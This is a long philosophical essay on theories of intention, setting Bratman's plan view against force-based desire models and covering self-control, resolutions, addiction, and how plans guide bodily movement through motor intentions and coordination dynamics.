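Bratman's example of a tie is a driver who can take route 101 or route 280 to San Francisco and finds them equally attractive. Suppose her desire to get there has a strength of 10 and each route gives her a 95 per cent chance of arriving on time. The force towards each route is then 9.5. On Ridge's account, she cannot yet intend to take either, because a desire counts as an intention only if no competing desire is equally strong.

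Tolvanen suggests that a defender of Sinhababu could let her form a further desire to take 101. Its cause might be trivial, such as her being slightly more responsive to things on one side. This seems no worse than Bratman's account, since he says that a shopper's choice between identical boxes of cereal may have only a neurophysiological explanation.

How she sticks to her choice at the junction is harder to explain. If the new desire has a strength of 0.1, the force towards 101 is 9.6, and she will switch if her chance on 280 rises from 95 to 97 per cent. If it has a strength of 3, she will not switch because of such small changes. But if traffic cuts her chance on 101 to 70 per cent, the total force towards 101 is still 7 + 3 = 10, and she will take the worse route. Someone who has merely settled on 101 also ignores small changes, but if a large one makes her reconsider, she doesn't count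 her earlier choice as an attraction of the road. A desire could reproduce this only if it disappeared whenever the driver had good reason to reconsider, and it would then play the role that Bratman gives to intentions.

Her belief that she will take 101 cannot create the commitment either. Sinhababu holds that people infer such beliefs from knowing what they intend. While the two routes are still tied, she has not yet formed an intention from which she could infer the belief.

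### Tim's evening and Susie's change of mind

Tim intends to stay at a film from six until eight and also to be at a restaurant at seven. Sinhababu says that Tim has inconsistent beliefs about his evening, and that such cases are possible but rare because people can hold plainly contradictory beliefs but seldom do. Presumably Tim has never thought of the two arrangements together, so he would go to the cinema if reminded of the film and to the restaurant if reminded of dinner.

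This explains Tim's case well, but it doesn't count against Bratman, who holds that people should not have inconsistent intentions, not that they cannot. The explanation also works only if Tim believes he will carry out both plans. If he has a poor record of keeping appointments and expects to miss at least one of them, his beliefs may be consistent even though his plans conflict.

Susie's case is harder for Bratman. She has thought things through and intends to break up with Robert tonight. She already knows how he will plead and how blue his eyes are. She learns nothing new when he grins and invites her into the bedroom, but she decides he is worth keeping, even if he steals her money twice a week to buy cocaine. According to Sinhababu, she changes her mind because vivid images strengthen desires. Seeing Robert strengthens her desire for him, while her desire to keep her money stays the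 same.

As Tolvanen notes, Susie may still have been disposed to keep her intention until it gave way, so the case is compatible with some inertia. It shows that a desire can overturn an intention, but not that the intention was itself a desire. Yet Sinhababu has the advantage of being able to say when such reversals are likely, and in *Reply to Symposiasts* (2018) he explains how people can resist them. Susie could look away from Robert and picture her life without him, which would make that future more vivid. He concedes that it will be a long time before anyone can measure vividness precisely. Until then, a force theorist can predict which way Susie's desire will change, but not whether it will change enough to make her stay.

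### Firm and loose intentions

Sinhababu's third condition is all or nothing, because a desire either would or would not be strong enough to start the action. Yet if intentions are desires, one might expect them to come in degrees, as desires do, and he describes some intentions as firmer than others. Tanya leaves her table to get vodka, and changes her mind to tequila and back several times before she reaches the bar. She also intends to accept an excellent job, and doesn't waver about that. She firmly believes that she will accept it, and this belief excludes other plans more firmly than her belief that she will get vodka.

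An intention can be firm even when the desire behind it is weak, and unstable even when the desire is strong. A man may have only a weak desire to put the bins out and never waver, because nothing competes with it. Someone with two job offers may desire each intensely and keep changing her mind. On a force model, firmness should depend mainly on how far the strongest desire is ahead of its rivals and how much the strengths fluctuate.

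For Bratman, being settled is not a matter of degree in this way, but stability is, since some intentions are harder to reopen than others. The two views have different implications for a person who has decided between almost equally strong desires. If her firmness depends on how much stronger one desire is, she should waver as Tanya does at the bar. If deciding itself makes her resist reconsideration, she can hold firmly to a choice she made by a very small margin.

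### Usually consistent, or required to be?

Sinhababu says he is not offering an account of what makes action rational, so his explanation of why people usually keep their plans consistent leaves open why they should. If people regularly made inconsistent plans, his theory could explain that too, by citing different facts about their attention and beliefs. King has a similar worry about reasoning in general. People draw some fallacious conclusions as quickly and easily as valid ones, so a theory that only describes which thoughts lead to which may be unable to distinguish good reasoning from bad.

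Desire-belief accounts offer an explanation of why it is rational to take a means to an end. In *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, Mintoff considers Robert Audi's version, on which a person who intends to mow a lawn wants to mow it more than to do anything else. If desires can make actions rational, this desire, together with the belief that the mower needs fuel, makes it rational to refuel the mower. But the account does not explain what is wrong with Tim, who has one desire for the film and another for dinner, because people can reasonably have conflicting desires.

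The linked video games make it hard for a force theorist to add Bratman's demand for consistency to Sinhababu's account of what intentions are made of. The player wants to hit each target as a way of getting the reward, believes that aiming at it makes a hit more likely, and is already aiming. By Sinhababu's conditions, he intends to hit each target, although he knows he can't hit both. His strategy is still sensible, so if these conditions are enough for an intention, rational people can have intentions they know to be inconsistent. The demand would then have to be narrower than Bratman thought. It might apply only when people expect to do what they intend and rely on that expectation in making other plans.

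## Does a force model leave the agent in control?

Suppose Ana stops outside the café and judges that she ought to walk on, but she most wants to go in for coffee. On a simple force model, she will go in. A week later she makes the same judgement, wants coffee a little less, and walks on. R. Jay Wallace argued in two 1999 papers that if people act this way, Ana is not in control either time. He called the view he was attacking the hydraulic model.

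### Wallace's objection

Altehenger (2021), in *Deliberative Agency, Self-Control, and the Divided Mind*, reconstructs the objection and tries to answer it. In outline, it goes like this:

1. When people act intentionally, they act on their strongest desire.
2. A desire can stay as strong as it was after someone judges that she has most reason not to act on it.
3. So she acts on her judgement only if her strongest desire happens to agree with it.
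4. Whether they agree is not up to her, because she simply finds herself with the desires she has.
5. So she does not determine what she does by deliberating.

Wallace allows that people could still deliberate and reach conclusions if the hydraulic model were true. He objects that they would not control whether they acted on those conclusions. Even if Ana's strongest desire agreed with her judgement every day for a year, he would call this a "fortuitous coincidence", because she would not have brought the agreement about.

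"Coincidence" is too strong a word when deliberation changes what the agent is most inclined to do, as Ana's reasoning does when she gives up on the bus. The objection is more convincing when her judgement doesn't change how strong her desires are, as when she has thought about the fine and still wants the coffee more.

A natural reply is that she can then control herself, perhaps by thinking harder about the fine. Wallace answers that on the hydraulic model, self-control always works like a cold shower, in that people try to change the strengths of their desires and hope the right one wins. He thinks this makes them "passive bystanders" to their own actions. Altehenger finds this argument unconvincing by itself, since taking a cold shower is something a person does.

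Wallace therefore asks what makes Ana begin. If the thought of the fine just pops into her head, she hasn't done anything. If she calls it to mind on purpose, that is another intentional action, which on the hydraulic model results from whichever desire was strongest at the time. Wallace concludes that self-control either isn't something she does or is one more effect of her desires.

### The Law of Desire

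Philosophers call the principle in the first step the Law of Desire. Altehenger notes that no defender of the law would accept it in such a crude form. Ana's strongest desire this morning might be to see her sister in August, and she can't act on that at the café door. In Donald Davidson's 1970 version, if someone wants to do one thing more than another and believes herself free to do either, she will do the first intentionally if she does either intentionally. This version doesn't apply to Ana's desire about August, because she doesn't believe she is free to act on it this morning. It also allows for the possibility that she slips on the step and neither goes in nor walks on.

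These qualifications don't answer Wallace, because Ana knows that she is free to go in or walk on. Adding intentions to the model may not answer him either. Altehenger points out that the law is compatible with desires producing actions through intentions. If the strengths of Ana's desires determine which intention she forms and whether she keeps it, Wallace can repeat his objection. Altehenger also treats the law as a conceptual claim about intentional action, which again raises Reid's worry that it may be true only by definition.

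### A choice that desires do not fix

Wallace's alternative is volitionalism, the view that people have a capacity for choice that their desires do not constrain. He gives the example of a teacher who wants to go to the beach on the first warm day of the summer term. Wanting to go involves thinking that a day in the surf would be good, but the teacher can have this thought without accepting it as a reason to skip his class. He could choose either way with the same desires, and he would still be choosing if he went against his better judgement.

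The agent chooses a plan of the form "I shall do this, in these circumstances, in order to achieve that," an idea Wallace credits to Bratman. Volitionalism is therefore a plan view. It also holds that a plan gets its power from the agent, who commits herself to it by choosing it.

In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a reviewer of Wallace's essays observes that control seems to be a causal notion, so something should cause a person to form one intention and not another. Wallace can't cite desires and beliefs as the cause, which seems to leave only the agent. Suppose a second teacher has the same desires, beliefs and character as the first, and goes to his class. Each can give a reason for what he did, but nothing about them before they chose explains why they acted on different reasons. It then looks like luck that the second teacher did what he thought best, and Wallace made much the same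 objection to the hydraulic model. The reviewer adds that defenders of the hydraulic model may think Wallace begs the question by demanding such direct control.

In 1949, Gilbert Ryle raised a difficulty for the view that an action is voluntary because an act of will causes it. If the act of will is also voluntary, it needs another act of will to cause it, and so on without end. If it is not voluntary, it is hard to see how the action could be. In *Willing and Wanting*, Vogelmann (2021) replies that the will is a capacity for practical reasoning that produces a plan. People actively engage in this reasoning, even though they need not first decide to.

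Vogelmann thinks we need the will to explain how people choose their goals. Like Larry at the barber's, a person can decide to act for only one of two goals that the same action would serve. Force models have difficulty explaining this. If the model adds pulls together, both desires contribute to the action. If only the strongest desire causes the action, the person has a single motive, but could not have acted on the other desire unless the strengths had been different. However, a force theorist can also use Vogelmann's reply to Ryle. If people can actively reason without first deciding to, perhaps they can also actively control themselves without a further act of control to start it.

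### Resisting the strongest desire

Control at the moment of temptation raises a problem even for those who don't share Wallace's worries. Three claims all seem true of someone who resists:

- She will act on her strongest desire if she acts intentionally.
- She most wants to give in.
- She intentionally resists, while still most wanting to give in.

These claims can't all be true. Philosophers call this the puzzle of synchronic self-control, where "synchronic" means at the same time as the temptation. Ana's crossing the road before she reaches the café doesn't raise this puzzle, because at that point she may still want to go to the library more than she wants coffee.

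One solution, which Altehenger attributes to Sinhababu, is to deny the second claim. If Ana walks past, she most wanted to resist, however it felt to her. This preserves the law, but it implies that people who say they resisted what they wanted most are always mistaken.

Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith argue that resisting a desire at the time is never an action. In their example, which Mele describes, someone who most wants to eat a cookie finds herself picturing cookies as lumps of fat. She doesn't summon the image, but it weakens her desire before she can act on it. This probably happens quite often. But their account accepts one half of Wallace's dilemma, because it attributes her restraint to an image she is merely lucky to have.

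Mele's own solution is that Ana can want coffee most and still want to remind herself of the fine, which she can do with her hand on the door. The reminder may then change which desire is strongest. This solution is weaker if Ana expects the reminder to stop her from getting coffee, because her desire for coffee, which is still her strongest, should then count against thinking about the fine.

In *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* (2020), Julia Haas denies that anyone can overcome a strongest desire in this way. In The Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, she describes evidence that the mind has at least three decision systems: hardwired, habitual and deliberative. The system whose prediction is likely to be most accurate takes control, even if another system assigns a higher value to a different option. She applies this to Davidson's example of a man who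 judges it better to stay in bed but gets up to brush his teeth. His habitual system takes control because it has a good record in familiar situations. On this model, Ana would pass the café because her deliberative system was in control, without having to overrule a stronger desire.

### Dividing the mind

Chandra Sripada solves the puzzle by dividing motivation into a deliberative system and an impulsive one. Deliberative desires normally agree with a person's judgement about what she has most reason to do, while impulsive desires are largely independent of it. Only deliberative desires can start an act of self-control, and impulsive desires cannot strengthen or weaken the motivation for it.

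Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana's deliberative desire to walk on has a strength of 7 and her impulsive desire for coffee has a strength of 9. If she does nothing, she goes in for coffee. But the strength of her desire for coffee doesn't count against starting to control herself, so she can start even though she wants coffee most. She might picture the coffee as lukewarm and overpriced until her desire for it drops to 5. Or she might block the desire, so that it keeps its strength of 9 but does not lead to action.

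Altehenger uses this account to answer Wallace. She accepts that acts of self-control are intentional and that desires cause them. But she denies that this makes people passive, because these desires help them do what they judge best. Wallace's description of desires as forces that people merely find in themselves suits impulsive desires, but she thinks it is misleading for desires whose role is to put a judgement into practice.

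Blocking looks like a departure from the hydraulic model, since a person who blocks her strongest desire doesn't act on it. Altehenger replies that strength is a disposition, so a desire can keep its strength while blocked. Ana acts on her strongest deliberative desire if she succeeds in controlling herself, and otherwise on the strongest of all her desires. Altehenger thinks this preserves the core of the hydraulic model, because the strengths of desires still determine action. But it changes the Law of Desire considerably. For readers who think it changes too much, she points to William Alston's version, in which self-control works only by altering the strengths of desires, and which can give the same answer to Wallace's dilemma.

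A critic could grant all this but object that it covers only what people do after making a judgement, and not whether they play an active part in reaching it. Altehenger says they do, because deliberation consists partly of mental actions, such as bringing considerations to mind. It can also require self-control. While a dieter is still deciding whether to eat the donut in front of her, it may hold her attention and make eating it seem the better option, unless she turns her attention to the reasons against it. Altehenger proposes that here, too, only deliberative desires cause the mental actions.

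Deliberative desires are supposed to follow from the agent's judgement, but they can also help to produce it without circularity, because the desires before and after the judgement can be different. A general desire to think carefully may lead the dieter to a fair judgement, which then gives her a specific desire to leave the donut alone.

Altehenger describes her proposal as schematic. She does not defend the division between the two kinds of desire in detail, or argue against those who explain self-control without such a division. In the Brains Blog discussion, Zina Ward warns that a view of this sort "is only as solid as the partitions it relies on". The answer to Wallace also faces a difficulty. Altehenger suggests elsewhere that deliberative desires agree with a person's judgement when the system is working normally, but Ana has no more control over whether her system is working normally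 this morning than over how much she wants coffee.

I don't think this objection is decisive, because Wallace's capacity for choice must also be in working order, and people don't choose that either. If being in control required controlling everything that control depends on, nobody would ever be in control. I am more doubtful about an optional part of the proposal, Altehenger's concession to Wallace that actions caused by impulsive desires are not genuine exercises of agency. If Ana buys an ice cream on a whim and has nothing against doing so, she seems to be exercising her agency as fully as anyone.

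### Resolutions

In the cases so far, the tempted person still judges that she ought to resist. Richard Holton is more interested in people whose judgement changes. In the Brains Blog discussion, Nora Heinzelmann describes a diner who resolves to skip dessert because overeating would ruin her sleep. At dinner, she finds she prefers the dessert. Psychologists and economists explain such reversals by delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the further off it is.

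One common formula divides a reward's value by 1 + kD, where D is the delay and k measures impatience. Suppose the dessert is worth 6 to her and the sleep 10, the sleep comes four hours after the dessert, and k is 0.25 an hour. Eight hours before dinner, the dessert is worth 6/3 = 2 and the sleep 10/4 = 2.5, so she prefers the sleep. At the table, the dessert is worth 6 and the sleep 10/2 = 5. If she acts on her current preference, she orders the dessert. Being able to act on her present judgement won't help her if that judgement has changed along with her preference.

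Holton answers that someone who expects to be tempted by dessert can resolve in advance to skip it. In *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016), Alida Liberman describes such a resolution as a pair of intentions, one to skip dessert and one not to let temptation change her mind. Ferrero (2012), reviewing Holton's work, adds that keeping a resolution can take an active effort of willpower. Holton argued in *How is strength of will possible?* (2003) that willpower is a distinct faculty, not reducible to beliefs and desires. He drew on experiments in which self-control seemed to tire with use, like a muscle, though later attempts to replicate such findings have had mixed results. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Holton's 2009 book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, also questions what evidence could show that willpower is separate from the power people use in other mental work.

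Liberman objects that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first. If wanting the dessert can lead the diner to think that skipping it is pointless, it can surely lead her to think that her resolve was pointless too. Bruxvoort (2021), in *Conflicted Rational Animals*, has the same doubt and recommends that people cultivate their inclinations so that they are less tempted. This is good advice, but it takes years to follow, so it won't help the diner tonight.

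The objection is strongest if a resolution has to outweigh the temptation. It is weaker if a resolution works by keeping the diner from reconsidering, because she may then order coffee and ask for the bill before her judgement changes. She still needs some way to avoid reconsidering, though. Planning ahead doesn't remove the need for effort either. Irving and colleagues note in *Will-powered* (2022) that people typically use willpower to carry out their plans for avoiding temptation. For example, Ana may plan to cross the road before the café and still find it hard to cross.

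### Addiction as a test

Addiction is a good test of whether a plan can win without a force of its own, because the opposing desire is exceptionally strong and responds little to judgement. Holton and Berridge (2013), in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, argue that addictive drugs act on a brain system that produces wanting and can do so without any liking. In one set of experiments, Cindy Wyvell gave rats amphetamine injections and then kept them off the drug for ten days. When they heard a sound associated with a reward, they pressed a lever twice as often as rats that had never had the injections. Holton and Berridge think human addicts acquire similar lasting dispositions. Seeing the drug, or a place where they used to take it, can produce a craving long after withdrawal, even if they expect no pleasure from taking the drug.

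Holton and Berridge place these cravings somewhere between desires and intentions. A person weighs an ordinary desire when she deliberates, but a craving tends to lead straight to action unless she stops it. Yet addicts often do stop it. Smokers wait to smoke until their flight has landed, and addicted anaesthetists and airline pilots are remarkably good at giving up when they face random drug tests and dismissal if they fail one. Holton and Berridge conclude that the relative strengths of desires do not fully determine what people do, and that we must also take account of self-control.

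The pilots are weaker evidence for this than they seem. A pilot who wants to keep his job, and expects to lose it if he takes a single dose, has a strong desire that opposes his craving. Someone with a vague worry about his health may think that one more dose will hardly matter. Sinhababu's formula multiplies the strength of a desire by how much an action changes the probability of satisfying it, so it predicts that the pilot will be better at resisting. Holton and Berridge themselves say that people use self-control more when they have a strong motive for it and believe it will work.

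Prior intentions are a better test. Holton and Berridge say that forming an intention and then acting on it without reconsidering seems to help people control themselves, though they think it's unsettled how well such techniques work against addictive cravings. Suppose two addicts have equally strong cravings and the same reasons to stop, but only one has resolved to walk home by a route that avoids his dealer. If he does better, the resolution has made a difference. Part of the explanation may be that this route exposes him to fewer of the cues that set off his craving.

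If he meets the dealer anyway and still walks on, the resolution must have some causal power, but it need not pull harder than the craving. Railway points can divert a heavy train without pulling harder than its engine. Sripada's blocking and Holton's willpower work in roughly this way. A defender of the unrevised Law of Desire has to say instead that resolving gave the man a new desire or strengthened an old one. These explanations differ over whether the craving keeps its full strength while he resists it. Many people report that it does, and Altehenger counts this in Sripada's favour. But this evidence is limited, because how strong a desire feels may be a poor guide to how strongly it inclines someone to act.

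## How does a plan guide bodily movement?

Suppose Ana has walked past the café and her bus pulls in. Her plan includes boarding the bus, and she puts her foot on the step on purpose. But the plan doesn't specify how high to lift her foot, how hard to push off with the other leg or where to hold the rail. She could not have settled these details at breakfast, because they depend on how close to the kerb the driver stops and who is already holding the rail. A plan with an instruction for every possibility would be unmanageable, and she would have no time to consult it as she stepped up.

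### Three levels of intention

In *The phenomenology of action*, Pacherie (2008) tries to close this gap with three levels of intention. A distal intention is much like Bratman's future-directed intention. A proximal intention fits the plan to the agent's current situation and includes the decision to start now. A motor intention represents a movement in a form the body can carry out. Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019) revised the model in *Intentions*.

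| Level | Content | Timescale | Feedback it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distal | Concepts and descriptions, such as "take the bus to the library" | From well before the action until it is over | Whether each step has worked, and whether going on still fits the agent's reasons, values and other plans |
| Proximal | The action in the scene she perceives, such as "get on that bus now" | The pace of conscious perception and thought | Whether the immediate goal is going well, as far as she can see |
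| Motor | Movements, with their direction, force and grip | Fractions of a second | Sensations and predictions about the body, mostly outside awareness |

At breakfast, Ana formed the distal intention to take the bus, before she knew which vehicle would come. When she sees a bus with the right number, she forms a proximal intention to board that bus by the front door. Attending to the step gives her motor system a target, which it uses to compute how to lift her foot onto the step.

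The higher levels stay active while she moves. If the driver shuts the front door, she can go to the middle one without giving up her plan to take the bus. If she sees that taking the last space would leave a man on crutches at the stop, she may step back because she isn't willing to cause that side effect. Pacherie calls the monitoring of side effects collateral control, and assigns it to the distal level when it concerns the agent's values or her other plans.

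Many researchers explain control at the motor level with internal models, which imitate how the body and its surroundings behave. One kind computes the commands that would move Ana's foot from where it is to where it should be. A second kind receives a copy of those commands and predicts their result. If the prediction doesn't match the goal, the motor system can correct the commands before any sensation returns from the leg. Later it compares the prediction with the sensation from the foot and uses the difference to improve the next prediction. People notice such predictions when they climb stairs in the dark and step up for a stair that isn't there.

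Pacherie cites an experiment by Yves Rossetti and his colleagues as evidence that the motor level has some independence. People pointed at a green target, with instructions to follow it if it jumped but to stop if it changed colour, even if it also jumped. When the target jumped and changed colour, they made fast corrections, at around 200 to 290 milliseconds, and pointed at the new position instead of stopping. The motor system had used the change of position before the people could act on the change of colour.

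The model also offers an explanation of Davidson's climber, whose grip loosens because the thought of dropping his companion unnerves him. Mylopoulos and Pacherie suggest that in many such cases, no motor intention links the intention to the movement. The climber's hand opens, but nothing in him represents and guides the opening. This explanation works for a grip that simply fails, but less well if nerves could trigger a fully guided movement, because the motor intention would then be present and the action would still seem not to be his.

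### Brozzo's single hierarchy

Brozzo uses an example to support the view that one intention can cover both planning and acting. A woman decides on Monday to swim the English Channel at six on Tuesday morning. If that intention ended when she entered the water, she would have no reason to keep swimming. So the intention she formed in advance also sustains the action. Partway across, she decides to swim round an obstacle, and then to do so using breaststroke. The decision to go round is more detailed than the decision to cross, but less detailed than the decision to use breaststroke. If detail is what makes an intention present-directed, nothing determines whether the decision to go round is present-directed.

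Brozzo also distinguishes how detailed an intention is from when the person acts on it. In an example of Mele's, Wilma sees a baby leaning out of a fourth-storey window and starts running before she knows how she will save him, so her intention moves her while it is still vague. Someone can also plan a movement in detail days ahead.

Brozzo therefore proposes one kind of intention, arranged in a hierarchy. The intention to do A lies above the intention to do B if the agent can do A by doing B. Ana can get to the library by taking the bus, and she can take the bus by getting on this one, so her intentions form a column that she can extend at any time. The hierarchy resembles the tree structure of plans, except that each level is a separate intention that can itself cause action.

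Brozzo's account is simpler, and Pacherie already accepts part of it, since she holds that distal intentions last until the action ends. Keestra (2014), in *Sculpting the space of actions*, adds that Pacherie exaggerates her difference from earlier writers. Bratman always meant future-directed intentions to keep coordinating action, and Searle came to agree that a prior intention does more than start an action. "Distal" and "proximal" are still useful names for two functions, but it doesn't follow that Ana replaces one kind of state with another when the bus arrives.

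The motor level is harder to fit into a single hierarchy. In *Motor Intentions*, Brozzo argues that some of Pacherie's motor intentions break the rules that intentions should follow. People can't always become aware of these motor intentions or combine them with their beliefs, so they can't always make them consistent with their other plans. The pointing experiment seems to be an example, because people corrected a movement they had agreed to stop. Mylopoulos and Pacherie answer that motor intentions meet the demand for consistency indirectly, because proximal intentions limit which motor intentions form and the higher levels normally detect and correct mismatches.

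That answer explains why people's movements usually suit their plans, but it doesn't show that motor representations are themselves intentions, if to intend something is to be settled on doing it. Ana has settled on getting on the bus without settling on lifting her foot 31 centimetres. Her motor representations seem better described as carrying out her intention.

### Matching concepts to movements

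Whatever we call the motor states, something must connect them to the plan, even though the plan consists of concepts and they do not. In *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, Stephen Butterfill and Corrado Sinigaglia asked how plans and motor states match, which philosophers now call the interface problem.

Their own solution is that an intention can point to a motor representation without translating it. Someone giving directions can say "follow that route" while pointing to a line on a map, without describing every bend. Likewise, Ana's intention might amount to "do that", where "that" refers to whatever her motor representation specifies. Mylopoulos and Pacherie object that the person pointing must already know which line to point to. The proposal doesn't explain how Ana's intention picks out the representation for stepping up rather than the one for kicking the kerb.

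One proposal is that a motor schema connects a plan to bodily movement. The schema stores what is common to all actions of one type, such as the order and relative timing of the movements in reaching, and leaves distances and angles open. People acquire a schema by performing the action, and practice links the schema to a concept of that action. A figure skating fan may have a concept of the triple salchow from watching it, but if she has never performed one, she has no schema for it, so deciding to perform one doesn't trigger the right movements.

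Joshua Shepherd suggests instead that some intentions have two formats at once. He draws on experiments in which people reach for a target without seeing their arm, while a screen shows a distorted version of its path. If they deliberately aim at a neighbouring target to compensate, their errors disappear at first, but their reaches then drift because the motor system keeps adapting relative to the place they are aiming at. The intention evidently sets the point around which the motor system learns. But as Mylopoulos and Pacherie say, close coordination between two states with different formats would explain this too.

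Motor schemas are the most developed of these solutions, though much of the explanation depends on learning that nobody has described in detail. There is good evidence that concepts influence movement. McIntosh and Lashley used two familiar British brands of matchbox, one 25 per cent larger than the other, and made a replica of the larger box at the size of the smaller one. People opened their hands wider for the replica than for a real box of the same size, so their knowledge of the brand affected their grip.

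This influence is weaker than control. Daniel Burnston distinguishes the view that an intention determines the motor representation from the view that the intention only biases the representation, making some movements more likely than others. Mylopoulos and Pacherie favour the second view. For example, Ana's intention directs her attention to the step, and she gets the height from what she sees.

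### An intention inside an equation

Kelso and Schöner instead described the intention in the same mathematical terms as the movement. They studied a task in which people point both index fingers forward and wag them from side to side. In the in-phase pattern, the fingers move towards each other and then apart, and in the anti-phase pattern they move in parallel, like windscreen wipers. People can keep up either pattern at a moderate speed. As they speed up, the anti-phase pattern breaks down and the fingers slip into the in-phase one, but they don't switch from in-phase to anti-phase.

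Relative phase, φ, measures how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is 0° in the first pattern and 180° in the second. In 1985 Hermann Haken, Kelso and Herbert Bunz described the task with a potential:

V(φ) = −a cos φ − b cos 2φ.

The fingers' relative phase behaves like a ball rolling downhill on a landscape whose height is V. Low points are stable patterns, and the ratio of b to a represents the speed of the movement (*coordination and haken kelso bunz model*, 2010). With a = 1 and b = 0.5, V is −1.5 at 0° (in-phase) and 0.5 at 180° (anti-phase), with a ridge of 0.75 between them at 120°. The in-phase valley is therefore 2.25 deep and the anti-phase valley only 0.25. Faster movement lowers b relative to a, and the anti-phase valley disappears once b falls below a quarter of a. *Movement Coordination* (2009) calls this probably the most extensively tested quantitative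 model of human movement.

Kelso, Scholz and Schoner (1988), in *Dynamics Governs Switching Among Patterns of Coordination in Biological Movement*, asked what happens when people change pattern on purpose. The slope of the landscape gives the rate at which φ changes:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ + random noise.

To represent the intention, they added

−θ(t − t₀) c_int sin(φ − ψ).

Here ψ is the relative phase the person intends, and c_int is the strength of the intention's influence. The step function θ is zero before time t₀ and one afterwards, so the term switches on at t₀. The term is a force that pulls the fingers towards the intended pattern.

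Four people took part. Each followed a metronome for ten cycles, continued without it for ten more, and then heard a tone, the signal to change pattern at once. The researchers timed the change from when the relative phase first left its old value until it settled near the new one. Changing from in-phase to anti-phase took about twice as long as changing back, and the difference was highly significant in each person.

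The model gives a similar result. Kelso and colleagues took a = 1, b = 0.5 and the size of the noise from earlier work on unintended changes, and set c_int at 10 to get switching times of roughly the right size. In the model, switching into the in-phase pattern then took 0.41 seconds on average, and switching out of it took 0.85 seconds. The difference between the two directions is better evidence than the size of the times, because they did not build it in.

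The equations also show where the difference comes from. When the intention switches on, the old pattern changes from the bottom of a valley to the top of a hill. The drop from there to the new pattern is 22 units for a change to in-phase and 18 for a change to anti-phase, because the old landscape increases the drop in the first case and reduces it in the second. A ball exactly on a hilltop doesn't move, so random wobbles have to start the change. The wobbles are larger in the anti-phase pattern because its valley was shallow, so the fingers leave that pattern sooner.

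Later experiments mostly support the difference. Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2018), in *Intentional Switching Between Bimanual Coordination Patterns*, gave people a live display of how their two limbs were moving together, and they too switched into in-phase movement faster than out of it. With the display, they could also perform patterns at 90° and 270° very effectively, so the landscape seems to depend on what people can see as well as on their bodies. Maslovat, Carter and Carlsen (2017), in *Response preparation and execution during intentional bimanual pattern switching*, found the difference in forearm movements when the signal to switch came at the midpoint or the turning point of the right arm's inward swing, but not when it came halfway between the two.

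The added term does not describe how the person comes to have the intention. Kelso and colleagues assumed that the intention takes effect instantly, and set t₀ at the moment when the fingers visibly began to change. Maslovat and colleagues studied the interval before that moment. On some trials they replaced the ordinary signal with a noise loud enough to startle, which is known to trigger movements that a person has already prepared. The ten participants began the change after an average of 257 milliseconds when startled and 395 milliseconds otherwise. The researchers concluded that people had prepared the new pattern while still performing the old one. This preparation is a small piece of planning, and the equation has no variable for it.

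### Is skilled action read off a plan?

Some critics think plans contribute much less to action than hierarchical accounts suggest. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman described watching people struggle with a photocopier whose help system treated everything they did as a step in a stored plan. The system often could not detect when they had misunderstood an instruction. Suchman concluded that people use plans as resources when they act, but that plans do not determine the course of the action. A canoeist above a set of rapids may plan to keep left and pass between two rocks, but once in the water she relies on her skill in responding to currents. The purpose of the plan is to put her in a good position to use that skill.

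Philip Agre and David Chapman supported a similar view with a program called Pengi (1987), which played a video game where a penguin kicks blocks of ice at killer bees. Pengi kept track of things by their current role, such as the bee that was chasing the penguin, and chose each move from what was happening at the time, without making a plan. In *What Are Plans For?* (1990), they contrasted plans as programs, which an agent executes, with plans as communication, which an agent has to interpret. Directions to a station are an example of the second kind, because "Turn left at the end of the street" is useful only to someone who can recognise the end of the street and avoid the traffic on the way.

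Hubert Dreyfus went further in *Intelligence Without Representation* (2002), drawing on Maurice Merleau-Ponty to argue that an expert doesn't need to represent a goal at all. A good tennis player feels a tension when her body departs from the best relation to the ball and the court, and she moves to reduce it. She may be unable to say what that relation is until she reaches it. Ana's behaviour on the crowded bus fits this description well. She shifts her feet as the bus brakes and edges away from a passenger who stands too close, without aiming at any particular distance.

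Dreyfus and his brother Stuart had also reported a test of the chess master Julio Kaplan in *Mind over Machine* (1986). Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard about once a second, and still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. Conscious deliberation is very unlikely to have produced his moves. But the test doesn't rule out fast, unconscious planning, or show that he had no intention of winning.

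Suchman's argument counts against plans that specify every movement, but Bratman's plans are partial, so he can agree that the canoeist's skill takes over in the water. Her decision to keep left still explains why she uses her skill on that side of the river. Agre and Chapman also accept that people use plans, and Pengi's game requires little of the coordination over time and with other people that Bratman thinks plans are for. Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon replied in 1993 that Pengi's ways of registering bees and blocks are symbols too. If so, Pengi has representations, but it doesn't follow that it has a plan.

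Felt tension is a good explanation of how Ana keeps her balance but a poor one of why she is on this bus, since she could have balanced equally well on the one behind it. Dreyfus could answer that choosing a bus is not skilful coping, but then his view would cover only part of action. Even within skilled performance, goals seem to matter. Keestra, following Harry Frankfurt, discusses musicians who have practised a piece so often that their hands follow it without conscious decisions. A musician notices a wrong note because it departs from the pattern she spent months deliberately learning. Mylopoulos and Pacherie mention several recent accounts of skill that combine thought and trained movement in this way, without treating either as the real source of control.

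### Plans above and forces below

A plan and a set of forces can work together in one action if they play different roles. In the finger task, the person's plan specifies the pattern ψ and the signal to wait for, and the dynamics of the limbs determine how the change unfolds. CESPA's *Intentional Dynamics* describes an intention more generally as a constraint on a system's local actions, in the way that the location of a target constrains how someone throws. This is close to the view that intentions bias movements without determining them.

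In Pacherie's model, movements already compete by strength at the lowest level. Seeing an object prepares several movements at once, and a proximal intention favours one of them. Pacherie follows Tim Shallice in holding that, without a proximal intention, the most strongly activated movement is carried out, so Ana may grasp the rail on the bus simply because she sees it.

Plans and dynamics can be combined only if neither is taken to explain all of action. Relative phase is a single number, and no value of it can represent "walk if the bus is late". A dynamical theory of Ana's morning would need variables for the bus, the time and the library, and an account of how she combines them, which would amount to describing her plan. But a plan doesn't explain why the fingers leave one pattern twice as fast as they leave the other.

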